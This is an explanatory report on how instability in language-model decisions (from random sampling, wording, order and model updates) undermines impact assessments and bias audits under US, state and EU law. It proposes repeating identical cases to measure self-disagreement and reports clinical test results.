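# Assessing the impact of language-model decisions that are not stable

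## What an impact assessment assumes about the system it describes

Organisations increasingly use large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to help make decisions about people. A model may read a job application and recommend whether to shortlist the applicant, read a complaint against a bank and propose a remedy, or read a patient's notes and judge how urgent the case is. An impact assessment is a documented study of how such a system affects people. It may cover differences between groups, the risk of harm, or both. Organisations and regulators keep relying on it long after testing ends.

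Impact assessments are difficult to write for language models because the same model can decide the same case differently when someone repeats, rewords or reorders the request, or after its supplier changes it. An assessor who tests a system in March has a record of what it did that month, under one wording. How well that record describes the decisions people receive in June depends on how these systems produce decisions.

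### From a résumé to a decision

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to each word that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for", after which their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one of these words, adds it to the text, and asks the model for a new set of probabilities. Repeating this step produces whole sentences. (The units are really tokens, which are often parts of words, but nothing here turns on the difference.)

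To get a decision from such a program, an organisation writes a prompt, the text that goes into the model. For a résumé screener, the prompt typically holds a job description, the criteria for shortlisting, the text of one résumé and an instruction about the form of the answer. Part of it may sit in a system prompt, a standing instruction that the software places before every request. The decision then depends on how probable "shortlist" and "reject" are as the next word after all that text. Jurafsky and Martin classify a sentence as favourable or unfavourable in the same way, by comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative".

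Ordinary software then reads the reply and acts on it. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models that make a series of clinical decisions about one patient. They read each decision from a named field in a structured reply. The field for escalation to intensive care holds "true" or "false". The urgency field holds a grade on an emergency-room scale, and the researchers counted 1 or 2 as high urgency. If a field was missing or unreadable, they recorded no decision.

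The organisation chooses the form of the model's answer. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tests the same set of résumés in six formats: shortlist or reject, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist marking each qualification as present, absent or unclear, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of four. Only the first gives a decision directly. Someone has to set a cutoff for scores and a number of places for rankings. The cutoff that best reproduced each model's own shortlisting decisions was 53 for one model and 73 for two others, so a score of 60 does not mean the same thing from every model.

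The model version, prompt, sampling settings, answer format and surrounding software together make up the configuration. The decisions applicants receive come from this whole configuration, although people speak loosely of assessing "the model".

### Why the output is a draw

When the software picks a word according to its probability, the choice is partly random. Suppose the probability of the answer "shortlist" for a particular résumé is 0.7. The applicant gets through on about seven runs in ten, and two runs on the identical résumé give different answers 42 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.3 for a yes followed by a no, and the same for the reverse). Many current models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Each word chosen becomes part of the text used to predict the next, so a small difference near the start can change the answer.

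A single recorded answer does not show any of this. Applicants with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.98 may both appear in the log as "shortlist". In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) compared three systems that decide what a financial firm should do about a customer's complaint. One returned probabilities for no action, a non-monetary remedy and a monetary remedy, so an assessor can see how close a case was. The other two returned one label per complaint, which is the more familiar arrangement.

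Temperature is a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. At temperature *T*, the software raises each of the model's original probabilities to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the textbook's four probabilities become roughly 0.58, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02, which makes the most likely word more likely and the unlikely words less likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely word approaches one, and at a setting of zero the software always chooses that word.

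An assessor cannot always remove chance by setting the temperature to zero. Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for programmers who call the company's models, gives a range of 0 to 1 with a default of 1, and warns that results at 0 "will not be fully deterministic". Bellibatlu and colleagues also found inconsistent results at zero with a model hosted by a provider, though three of the four models they ran on their own machines became consistent. Some configurations do not offer the option. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if the user asks for any temperature other than the default, according to the release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026).

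### Four ways a decision can shift

Repetition is the simplest case, since nothing in the input changes. In a pilot, Bellibatlu and colleagues gave a model exactly the same description of a patient with signs of heart damage twice, and it recommended intensive care only the first time.

Wording can change a decision even when the facts stay the same. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) rewrote résumés as paragraphs, polished prose or badly extracted text without changing the qualifications. For every language model they tested, all of them small and openly available, more than a quarter of the comparisons between two candidates came out differently. The organisation's own instructions could also be worded differently, since two competent people would rarely write them identically.

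Order and format are easy to overlook, but both can change a model's decision. A position effect is a change in the decision caused by where an option or candidate appears in a list, and its direction varies. The four models that Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, whereas Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found a slight advantage for candidates listed first. Format mattered when Roy and colleagues deleted three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé. One model lowered the average score it gave the résumé from 72.0 to 59.5, yet still shortlisted it every time they asked for a yes or no.

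Finally, the provider may change the model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes version drift from product drift. In version drift, behaviour changes while the identifier still refers to the same model. In product drift, the provider replaces, redirects or retires the model behind the identifier.

Arbitrariness means that an individual's outcome depends on things that should not matter, such as wording, order or chance. Priest measured it separately from group differences. A system can treat every group alike and still treat each person erratically.

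### Measuring differences between groups

Most assessments of hiring systems look for statistical evidence of disparate impact, which means that a neutral-looking practice produces worse outcomes for a protected group, whatever the intent. *The Uniform Guidelines on Employment Selection Procedures*, from SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organisational psychologists, notes that testing claims under the US guidelines do not allege intentional discrimination. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, says the underlying question for any screening device, old or new, is "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

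The usual measure is the adverse-impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The selection rate is the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. Under guidelines from 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) generally treats a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio above 0.80 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, and a ratio below 0.80 may not if it is based on small numbers. The commission has since moved to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

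In an invented example, a firm receives 1,000 applications from people in group A and 1,000 from people in group B. It screens them with a language model hosted by a provider. The firm sends the model one résumé at a time, once each, with a fixed prompt and the default temperature, and asks for "shortlist" or "reject". The model shortlists 300 applicants from group A and 250 from group B. The selection rates are 30 per cent and 25 per cent, and the adverse-impact ratio is 0.25 divided by 0.30, or 0.83.

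That is slightly above the traditional warning level of 0.80. If group A's figure stayed the same, ten fewer favorable decisions for group B would lower the ratio to exactly 0.80, and eleven fewer, out of 2,000 decisions in total, would put it below.

The ratio cannot show why the rates differ. Applicants in the two groups may have different work histories, or the screener may respond to their names. A counterfactual audit isolates the second possibility by submitting the same case twice and changing only a sign of group membership. The method comes from field experiments in which researchers sent employers fictitious applications under names associated with different races. Vohra and Ravikiran applied it to models in hiring, lending and medical triage. In each area, they put each of 12 base profiles under 40 names chosen to signal race and gender, which made 480 applications. They acknowledge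 that names are an imperfect signal because a name can also suggest social class.

A common way to report a counterfactual audit is the flip rate, the share of cases whose decision changes when one specified feature of the input changes. Suppose the invented firm submits each of 500 résumés twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B. The decision differs for 60 of them, a flip rate of 12 per cent. In 35 of those cases only the group A version passed, and in the other 25 only the group B version did, so the net advantage to group A is 10 résumés in 500, or 2 percentage points. The names may not have caused all 60 changes, because the screener might have changed its decision on some of those résumés even if the name had stayed the same. The firm would need a separate measurement to tell how many would have changed anyway.

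The two methods can disagree without either being wrong. A screener that ignores names may still produce a low ratio if its criteria favour careers that are more common in group A, and disparate impact covers that case too.

### What both measurements take for granted

The firm's ratio of 0.83 comes from one pass through 2,000 résumés. An assessor who reports it as a fact about the screener assumes that the system tested is the one applicants will encounter, and that it would make the same decisions again. The flip rate depends on the same assumption.

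For most of the history of employment testing, it was reasonable to assume that a selection procedure stayed the same from one use to the next. The EEOC's guidelines call for employers to administer and score selection procedures under standardised conditions. A multiple-choice test with a fixed key fits that description well, because two clerks who mark the same sheet arrive at the same mark. The guidelines also allow an employer whose numbers are too small to be reliable to use evidence from a longer period, which helps only if the procedure did not change during that period. A firm that uses a hosted language model can standardise the prompt and settings it sends, but it cannot fully standardise the output or control when the provider changes the model.

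Facchini states that every audit result assumes that the identifier the auditor used still refers to the same system. This assumption mostly holds for software an organisation builds and runs itself, because the organisation decides when to change it, but it is much less safe for a model accessed through someone else's service. On configuration, Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that "An audit certifies the interface and wording it tests." On their view, a firm that tests its screener with 1-to-5 ratings and then uses it to rank candidates has no evidence about the rankings. Decades before language models, the EEOC similarly warned that evidence good enough to justify using a procedure for pass-or-fail screening may be insufficient to justify using it for ranking.

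Even if the adverse-impact ratio is stable, the people shortlisted can change. If the invented firm ran its 2,000 résumés through the screener again tomorrow, it could again shortlist 300 people from group A and 250 from group B, and report the same ratio of 0.83, with only 240 of the original 300 from group A on the new list. The other 60 would have lost their places to 60 different people from group A.

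The firm needs to know whether the ratio would still be 0.83 on a second run, with another prompt the hiring manager found just as acceptable, or with next month's model. It also needs to know whether the screener would choose the same people. It cannot learn either from the calculation.

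## What the law asks an assessment to show

None of the laws covered here, which are US employment law, the newer state and city rules on automated decisions, and the EU AI Act, requires the invented firm to submit the same résumé twice. Regulators mostly ask for outcomes over a period, documents about the system, or notices to the people it affects. The rules differ more on what the firm must do after the model changes, and some don't address this.

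### Title VII and the four-fifths rule

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits employment discrimination, does not contain the four-fifths rule or any other ratio, and it sets no schedule for testing. A summary by the law firm Hinckley Allen, *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape*, gives the three steps of a disparate-impact case. The plaintiff first shows that a particular practice has a disparate effect. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

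The evidence in such a case usually comes from what happened to real applicants, and the employer is responsible for those outcomes whichever model produced them. This works fairly well for an unstable system, because the case does not depend on an earlier test. The "particular practice" is harder to identify when a firm ran its screener on one model until February and on another from March, and the statute has no provision for this.

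The 0.80 level comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal agencies issued in 1978. Courts consult the Guidelines but need not follow them. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the Guidelines require an employer whose selection procedure produces adverse impact to conduct a formal validation study to show that the procedure is job-related. Employers should also check for adverse impact at least once a year for each group that makes up 2 per cent or more of the labour force.

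The Guidelines address repeatability in one short passage. Employers who defend a procedure on the ground that it samples the work itself should, where feasible, estimate its reliability, meaning how far it gives the same result when repeated. This is the closest US federal employment guidance comes to calling for a repeat test. The Guidelines also discuss when a validation study becomes out of date. They mention changes in the job and the labour market, but not changes in the test while the employer is still using it.

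### The dispute over the Guidelines

The Guidelines may soon disappear. In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are constitutional as the commission interprets and applies them. On 9 June the department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, answered that they are not and concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the statute.

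The Justice Department's main reason was that the Guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race. An employer could be liable for unequal hiring results whatever its likely intent, so it had a motive to adjust its decisions until the results evened out. The opinion also rejected the validation requirements, saying they "radically deviate" from what the business-necessity defence requires. It said common selection procedures should instead count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise. That presumption would matter a great deal for language-model screeners, because a firm that does not have to show that its screener measures anything relevant to the job has little legal reason to check whether it does so consistently.

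The law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* summarises a published response by former leaders of the enforcement agencies. They argue that Supreme Court decisions over many years have treated the ban on intentional discrimination and the disparate-impact provisions as compatible. They also object that the department relied on Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), which no other justice joined. The majority in that case had already addressed the supposed conflict by allowing race-conscious action to avoid disparate-impact liability only where the employer has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable. The former leaders have the stronger position on the law as courts now apply it, because an executive-branch opinion does not overrule the Supreme Court or repeal an act of Congress.

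The opinion does affect what federal agencies do, though an executive order of April 2025 had already directed them to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate-impact liability, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. After the opinion, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed references to the Guidelines from the regulations on federal hiring. The EEOC's own rescission has taken longer. The National Law Review reported that the government's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and the White House was still reviewing the draft in October. The Guidelines stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until a final rule takes effect, so an assessor should check the Federal Register before citing them as current.

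Employers would still face disparate-impact claims without the Guidelines, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) stresses, and applicants can bring those claims themselves. States also have their own laws. Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since 1 January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). If the rescission goes through, statisticians and lawyers will still use 0.80 as a convention, and the firm will still want to know its ratio.

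### New York City: an audit every year

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 makes the ratio compulsory for automated employment decision tools. Mayuga (2025), the commissioner of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, told a council committee that employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within one year of its use. The auditor must be independent of the employer and the vendor. Under the department's rules, the auditor calculates selection rates and ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer then publishes a summary of the audit.

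The city sets no passing mark. A tool with a ratio of 0.60 can have a valid audit, and this law does not stop an employer from continuing to use it. The auditor also does not have to run any case more than once. Audits usually use historical data with one decision for each applicant, which cannot reveal instability.

The law also does little to tie an audit to a particular model. The published summary must include the date of the audit and the tool's "distribution date", which the rules define as the date the employer began using it. Neither date identifies a model version, so both would remain accurate if the supplier replaced the model behind the invented firm's screener. A screener with a new model is arguably a new tool that needs its own audit, but the rules do not settle the question.

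The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, cite inconsistent handling of complaints, little proactive enforcement and inadequate review of the bias audits. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), from the compliance site RiskTemplate, reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible breaches among 32 companies where the city had found one. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, but with that record it is unlikely to notice when a supplier changes a model.

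### Colorado: notice of a change, but no assessment

Colorado nearly had a general duty to reassess. Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, would have required organisations using high-risk AI systems to complete an impact assessment every year and again within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification. Businesses objected to the burden, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*, and the state postponed the law before it applied. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

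The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops the impact-assessment duty and does not require firms to assess their systems, test them for bias or calculate a ratio. Developers must instead give deployers, the statute's term for organisations that use their systems, a description of intended uses, known limitations and instructions for monitoring. The Colorado Department of Law's draft regulations from August, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), add that developers should specify monitoring methods, including, where appropriate, analysing aggregate data and reviewing the output behind a particular decision. Deployers therefore receive advice on how to measure their systems but have no express duty to produce or publish a measurement.

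The new law is more specific about changes to the system. It defines a "material update" as any update, patch or new version, including a change to model parameters or default settings, that the developer knows or should know is likely to materially affect the system's outputs or performance in its intended use. Routine maintenance and bug fixes without such an effect do not count. Developers must notify deployers of material updates within a reasonable time, and public release notes are enough only if the developer also tells each deployer about them directly. Developers must keep version identifiers and change logs for three years. For the same period, deployers must keep the records they need to demonstrate compliance, which "may include" version identifiers.

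Nobody might owe the invented firm a warning when the model changes, because the firm uses its own prompt with a general-purpose model. The notice duty covers technology that a developer marketed, configured, contracted or licensed for consequential decisions, and the supplier of a general-purpose model may have done none of these. The firm is probably not a developer either, because the definition excludes an organisation that builds a system for internal use and does not offer it to others. The firm would still owe its applicants notices and explanations. A firm that buys a finished screener is better placed. Under the August draft, a company that builds another developer's language model into its product must make reasonable efforts to obtain the upstream documentation, and must pass it on.

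Within 30 days, the deployer must also give rejected applicants a description of the decision and the part the system played in it, and explain how to request further details, including the system's version number. The August draft also requires the principal reasons for the outcome, and a deployer that cannot explain them accurately does not comply. An unstable screener could make this difficult, a problem the draft does not mention. If the deployer tells an applicant that a lack of experience was the principal reason, but the same résumé would have passed on a second run, the explanation leaves out something important.

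Colorado circulated a revised draft of its rules on 6 October, and the Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page confirms that the office must adopt final rules before 1 January. Under the revised draft, regulators would presume that a system materially influenced a decision if the person deciding had reviewed its output and the outcome matched. Crenshaw (2026), setting out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argues that this would cover a trained reviewer who reached the same conclusion independently. The objection has some force, but without the presumption regulators would have to rely on the reviewer's own account. An assessor could get better evidence by checking how often reviewers depart from the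 output, particularly in cases where the system contradicts itself.

Complying with the Colorado statute is not a defence to a discrimination claim. Developers and deployers remain liable under the state's anti-discrimination laws, with fault divided between them. A firm that stops measuring group differences because assessments are no longer required would be taking a considerable risk.

### California: reassessment after a material change

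California kept its assessment requirement. The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted the regulations in July 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026, according to its *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology* page. Because the regulations grew out of privacy law, a business assesses an activity that processes personal information. It decides whether the risks to consumers' privacy outweigh the benefits to consumers, the business, other stakeholders and the public, according to The WBK Firm's *State Regulatory Developments*. The business may have to weigh unlawful discrimination among the harms, but the regulations do not prescribe a ratio or repeated runs.

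Businesses must complete the assessment before they start a covered activity, and have until the end of 2027 for activities already under way. They must update it at least every three years, and within 45 days of a material change, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. Under the regulations, a change is material if it creates new negative impacts, makes known ones larger or more likely, or weakens the safeguards.

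That definition fits language models well because it depends on what a change does to people, not on how large it looks in a release note. But a firm can tell whether a new model has made a harm more likely only by comparing decisions before and after the change. If it doesn't, it may not realize that the 45-day deadline applies, and so may miss it. Businesses must send the California Privacy Protection Agency a summary of their assessments and attest that they completed them by 1 April 2028, according to the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The agency and the state's attorney general can also demand the full reports (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025).

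Further duties on automated decisions begin on 1 January 2027, including advance notice, access to information and, in many cases, a right to opt out or appeal to a human. They apply only where technology substantially replaces human decision-making, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The duties don't apply if a human reviewer understands the output, considers the other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Colorado's test is much broader and can cover a tool that merely assists a decision.

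Under a California exception, an employer need not offer the opt-out or appeal if it uses the technology solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, and the technology works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. If the invented firm relies on this exception, it may later have to show that it meets these conditions. That would be hard if records showed that the screener often produces different decisions for identical résumés.

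Separate rules from California's employment regulator, in force since October 2025, treat anti-bias testing as relevant evidence in a discrimination case. They mention the quality, scope and recency of the testing. An employer that tested only once, before changing its model, would have weaker evidence than one that tested again after the change.

### The EU AI Act: consistent performance

The EU AI Act of 2024 has the most explicit stability requirement. It treats systems that filter job applications, assess creditworthiness or triage emergency patients as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate and robust to an appropriate degree and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The duty falls on the provider, the organisation that places the system on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Article 9 also requires providers to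 test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance.

The Act does not specify how often a system may contradict itself, or whether consistency covers two identical requests sent a minute apart. A provider could try to satisfy Article 15 with stable average accuracy, even if many individual decisions changed from run to run. That would be a weak reading of the word "consistently", and an assessment can avoid relying on it with little effort by running identical cases more than once.

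Article 27 requires a fundamental-rights impact assessment from public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses a résumé screener does not have to do one. Before first using the system, the organisations covered must describe how and how often they will use it, whom it may affect, the specific risks of harm, the human oversight, and their plans if something goes wrong. They must update the assessment when they consider that any of this has changed.

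Changing the model may count as a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements), and that affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The provider must repeat the conformity assessment after such a change. A provider that planned for model upgrades, and documented the tests each new version must pass, can argue that it foresaw the upgrade. That is harder to argue if the provider never considered upgrades and the new model behaves differently. The invented firm might well be the provider, since an organisation that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties.

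These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and Parliament and Council took up the proposal in 2026. An assessor should take the date from the current consolidated text, not the 2024 version.

### When the model changes in month two

| Regime | Regular schedule | Effect of a model change | Repeatability |
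|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII and the Uniform Guidelines | Annual check under the Guidelines | No specific trigger | Reliability estimate in some validation studies |
| New York City | Audit within one year of use | No specific trigger | Not mentioned |
| Colorado | None | Developer must give notice of a material update, where the law covers that developer | Not mentioned |
| California privacy rules | Every three years | Update within 45 days if the change is material | Not mentioned |
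| EU AI Act | Monitoring throughout the system's life | New conformity assessment after a substantial modification | Consistent performance, with no set test |

Suppose the invented firm completes a New York audit at the start of January, with a ratio of 0.83, and the supplier replaces the model at the start of February. Group A's selection rate stays at 30 per cent, but group B's falls from 25 to 20 per cent, so the ratio drops to 0.67. If applications arrive evenly, the new model makes eleven-twelfths of the year's decisions. The audit showing 0.83 is still valid during that time, and the firm's website still displays it.

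A regulator could infer from that audit that an independent auditor examined the tool within the past year and that the old model produced those selection rates for the applicants in the data. The regulator could not conclude anything about the tool from February onwards, because the new model might just as well have raised the ratio as lowered it.

To find out, the regulator would need the later decisions, each recorded with the applicant's group and the model version. A California official could then ask why the firm had not updated its risk assessment, and the firm could defend itself only with a comparison of the two models. A European authority could ask whether the provider had planned for the replacement. If the firm had logged decisions but not versions, it could still calculate a ratio for the whole year. That ratio would be about 0.68, but it would combine both models' decisions,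 and the firm could not show which model had caused it.

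## Repeating identical cases to measure self-disagreement

The hypothetical firm can measure how often its screener's decisions change by running the same résumés through it again, although the law rarely requires this. The firm does not need to know the applicants' groups, the correct decisions or how the model works internally. The instability floor is the share of repeated pairs in which the two decisions differ.

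### The procedure

The assessor starts with a set of real or realistic cases that includes borderline ones, because clear cases rarely reveal instability. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), researchers had a hosted model judge five times whether each answer met a marking criterion. About 3 per cent of its verdicts changed at least once, all on answers to which the model gave an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6 of meeting the criterion.

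The assessor then submits each case several times under the deployed configuration, starting a new conversation each time so that earlier answers are not in the model's context. The assessor has to bypass any cache, which stores replies and returns the stored copy when the same request arrives again, because it will make any system look stable. A fixed seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, has a similar effect. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues point out in *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) that five runs with the same seed amount to one draw repeated. The assessor should fix the seed only if the deployed system does.

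Each repeat of a prompt has to match the original character for character. In the pilot for their study of instability floors, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that the model had declined one prompt and that the reissued version contained extra text. Because the runs were not identical, they set aside the pilot's figure of 5 disagreements in 24. They recommend running the cases in random order and recording the time of each request. Spreading the runs over the hours when the real system operates also makes sense, because a provider's workload can affect the output.

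The assessor compares the decisions and ignores differences in wording. Software often retries automatically when it cannot read a reply, and if the log leaves out these retries, the assessor will miss some of the instability. If the deployed system retries, the test should too, and the assessor should record how often.

### From one applicant's odds to the floor

The earlier calculation for an applicant with a 0.7 chance of being shortlisted works for any chance *p*. A yes followed by a no has probability *p*(1 − *p*), and so does a no followed by a yes, so two independent runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This probability is zero for an applicant who always gets the same answer, 0.18 when *p* is 0.9, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when *p* is 0.5. The floor for a set of cases is the average of this probability across the set.

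If the software returns only a label, the assessor can't observe *p* directly but can estimate self-disagreement by counting the pairs of runs that disagree. When an applicant gets *k* approvals in *R* runs, each approval disagrees with each of the *R* − *k* rejections, so *k*(*R* − *k*) of the *R*(*R* − 1)/2 pairs disagree. For an applicant with seven approvals in ten runs, 7 × 3 = 21 of the 45 pairs disagree, so the estimate is 21/45, or 0.47.

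Putting the observed rate of 0.7 straight into the formula gives 0.42, but this method underestimates disagreement on average. For example, if two runs split, the observed rate is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.5, even though the only pair disagreed. Counting pairs avoids this bias. Over many repetitions of the test, the number of disagreeing pairs, *k*(*R* − *k*), averages *R*(*R* − 1)*p*(1 − *p*). Dividing by the total number of pairs, *R*(*R* − 1)/2, gives exactly 2*p*(1 − *p*).

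The overall selection rate cannot replace the test, because stable and unstable decisions can produce the same rate. The invented firm shortlisted 550 of its 2,000 applicants, or 27.5 per cent. Its records would look the same if every applicant had a 27.5 per cent chance in each run, in which case two runs would disagree on about 40 per cent of them, or if the same 550 applicants always passed, in which case two runs would never disagree.

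### The screener's floor

The firm picks 100 applicants at random and runs each résumé ten times. Suppose 80 of them always get the same answer and the other 20 have even odds of either answer. The floor is then 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10. Ten runs give 45 pairs per applicant, or 4,500 in total, and the firm should expect about 450 of those pairs to disagree, all from the same 20 applicants.

If the firm screened these 100 people twice, about ten would get a different answer the second time. Twenty people have unstable decisions, but a person with even odds gets the same answer twice half the time. A floor of 0.10 could also come from 100 applicants who each have about a 5 per cent chance of getting an unusual answer. The firm could ask a recruiter to read the twenty unstable résumés in the first situation, but in the second no small group would stand out. An assessor should therefore report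 the floor together with how many cases received zero approvals, one approval and so on.

The floor also matters for the firm's counterfactual audit, in which 12 per cent of decisions changed when the name did, because about 10 per cent might have changed even with the same name. The floor does not measure quality, since a screener that rejects everybody has a floor of zero.

### Why identical requests differ at temperature zero

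At ordinary temperatures, much of the disagreement comes from random word choice. Hosted models still vary at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely word, because of the way computers add numbers.

Computers store most of the numbers in a language model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Rounding makes the result of a long addition depend on the order in which the numbers are added. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, gives an example in which eight numbers that should add up to zero produce 102 different totals when their order is shuffled.

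The order of the additions depends on how the provider groups requests. Its servers process many users' requests together in batches to use the hardware efficiently. The fastest way to divide up the additions varies with the size of the batch, which varies with how many people are using the service. The same résumé can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at nine in the morning and at midnight. An identical batch would produce identical results, but customers can't control what else is in the batch.

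These differences are tiny, and they matter only when two possible next words are almost equally likely. The order of the two can then reverse, and all the later text builds on a different word. Thinking Machines asked an openly available model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers substituted calculations whose order does not depend on the batch, all 1,000 replies matched, which is strong evidence that the batch-dependent order had caused the differences.

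In their companion study, Bellibatlu and colleagues checked whether this affects clinical decisions. They sent the same requests 20 times each to two small models on their own machine, at temperature zero. When the machine handled one request at a time, all twelve combinations of model, prompt and seed setting produced the same text every time. When it handled other requests at the same time, four of the twelve produced more than one version. Asked for the most urgent action for a deteriorating patient, one model gave three different replies, which named the same action but differed in wording and in the type of shock given as the reason. This kind of variation may therefore change the text more often than the decision.

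A rounding difference is more likely to affect the decision if the model reasons at length first. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports especially large effects in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought. The number and version of the processors also matter. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) describes the same mechanism and notes that it still affects both live services and offline tests.

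Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) made one of the first systematic measurements in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They ran five models ten times on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. A single model's accuracy varied by up to 15 percentage points between runs. On college mathematics, OpenAI's GPT-4o never produced the same text in all ten runs of a question, but it chose the same option every time for half of the questions. A small model that the researchers ran on their own hardware, without the usual techniques for speeding it up, was fully repeatable. The models are old now, but the text can vary even when the answer does not, which is a good reason to count only decisions.

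### Floors measured on clinical decisions

In August and September 2026, Bellibatlu and colleagues measured in detail the floor for decisions about patients. They wrote 16 vignettes, or short descriptions of invented patients. Four were early drafts, and the other twelve gave a clear, an intermediate and a borderline case for each of four kinds of clinical task. The model went through a series of steps for each patient, and the researchers scored six yes-or-no decisions. They repeated the whole series ten times. Repeating every step matters for any system that works in steps, because an early choice changes what the model reads later, and disagreement can build up.

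For the main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, 374 of 4,320 pairs disagreed, a floor of 8.7 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 5.6 to 11.7). The floor was 2.2 per cent for escalation to intensive care and 17.9 per cent for advising caution about controlled substances, so the average describes neither decision well. Of the 96 combinations of vignette and decision, 75 came out the same way in all ten runs. The other 21 produced all the disagreement, which an assessor could not tell from the average alone.

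The researchers tested five more models on the same vignettes. The table gives the percentage of identical pairs that disagreed.

| Model | Intensive care | Any opioid | Referral | High urgency | Admission | Controlled-substance caution | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet | 2.1 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 20.0 | 6.7 |
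| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 14.2 | 17.9 | 8.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.7 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 4.6 | 14.7 | 9.5 |
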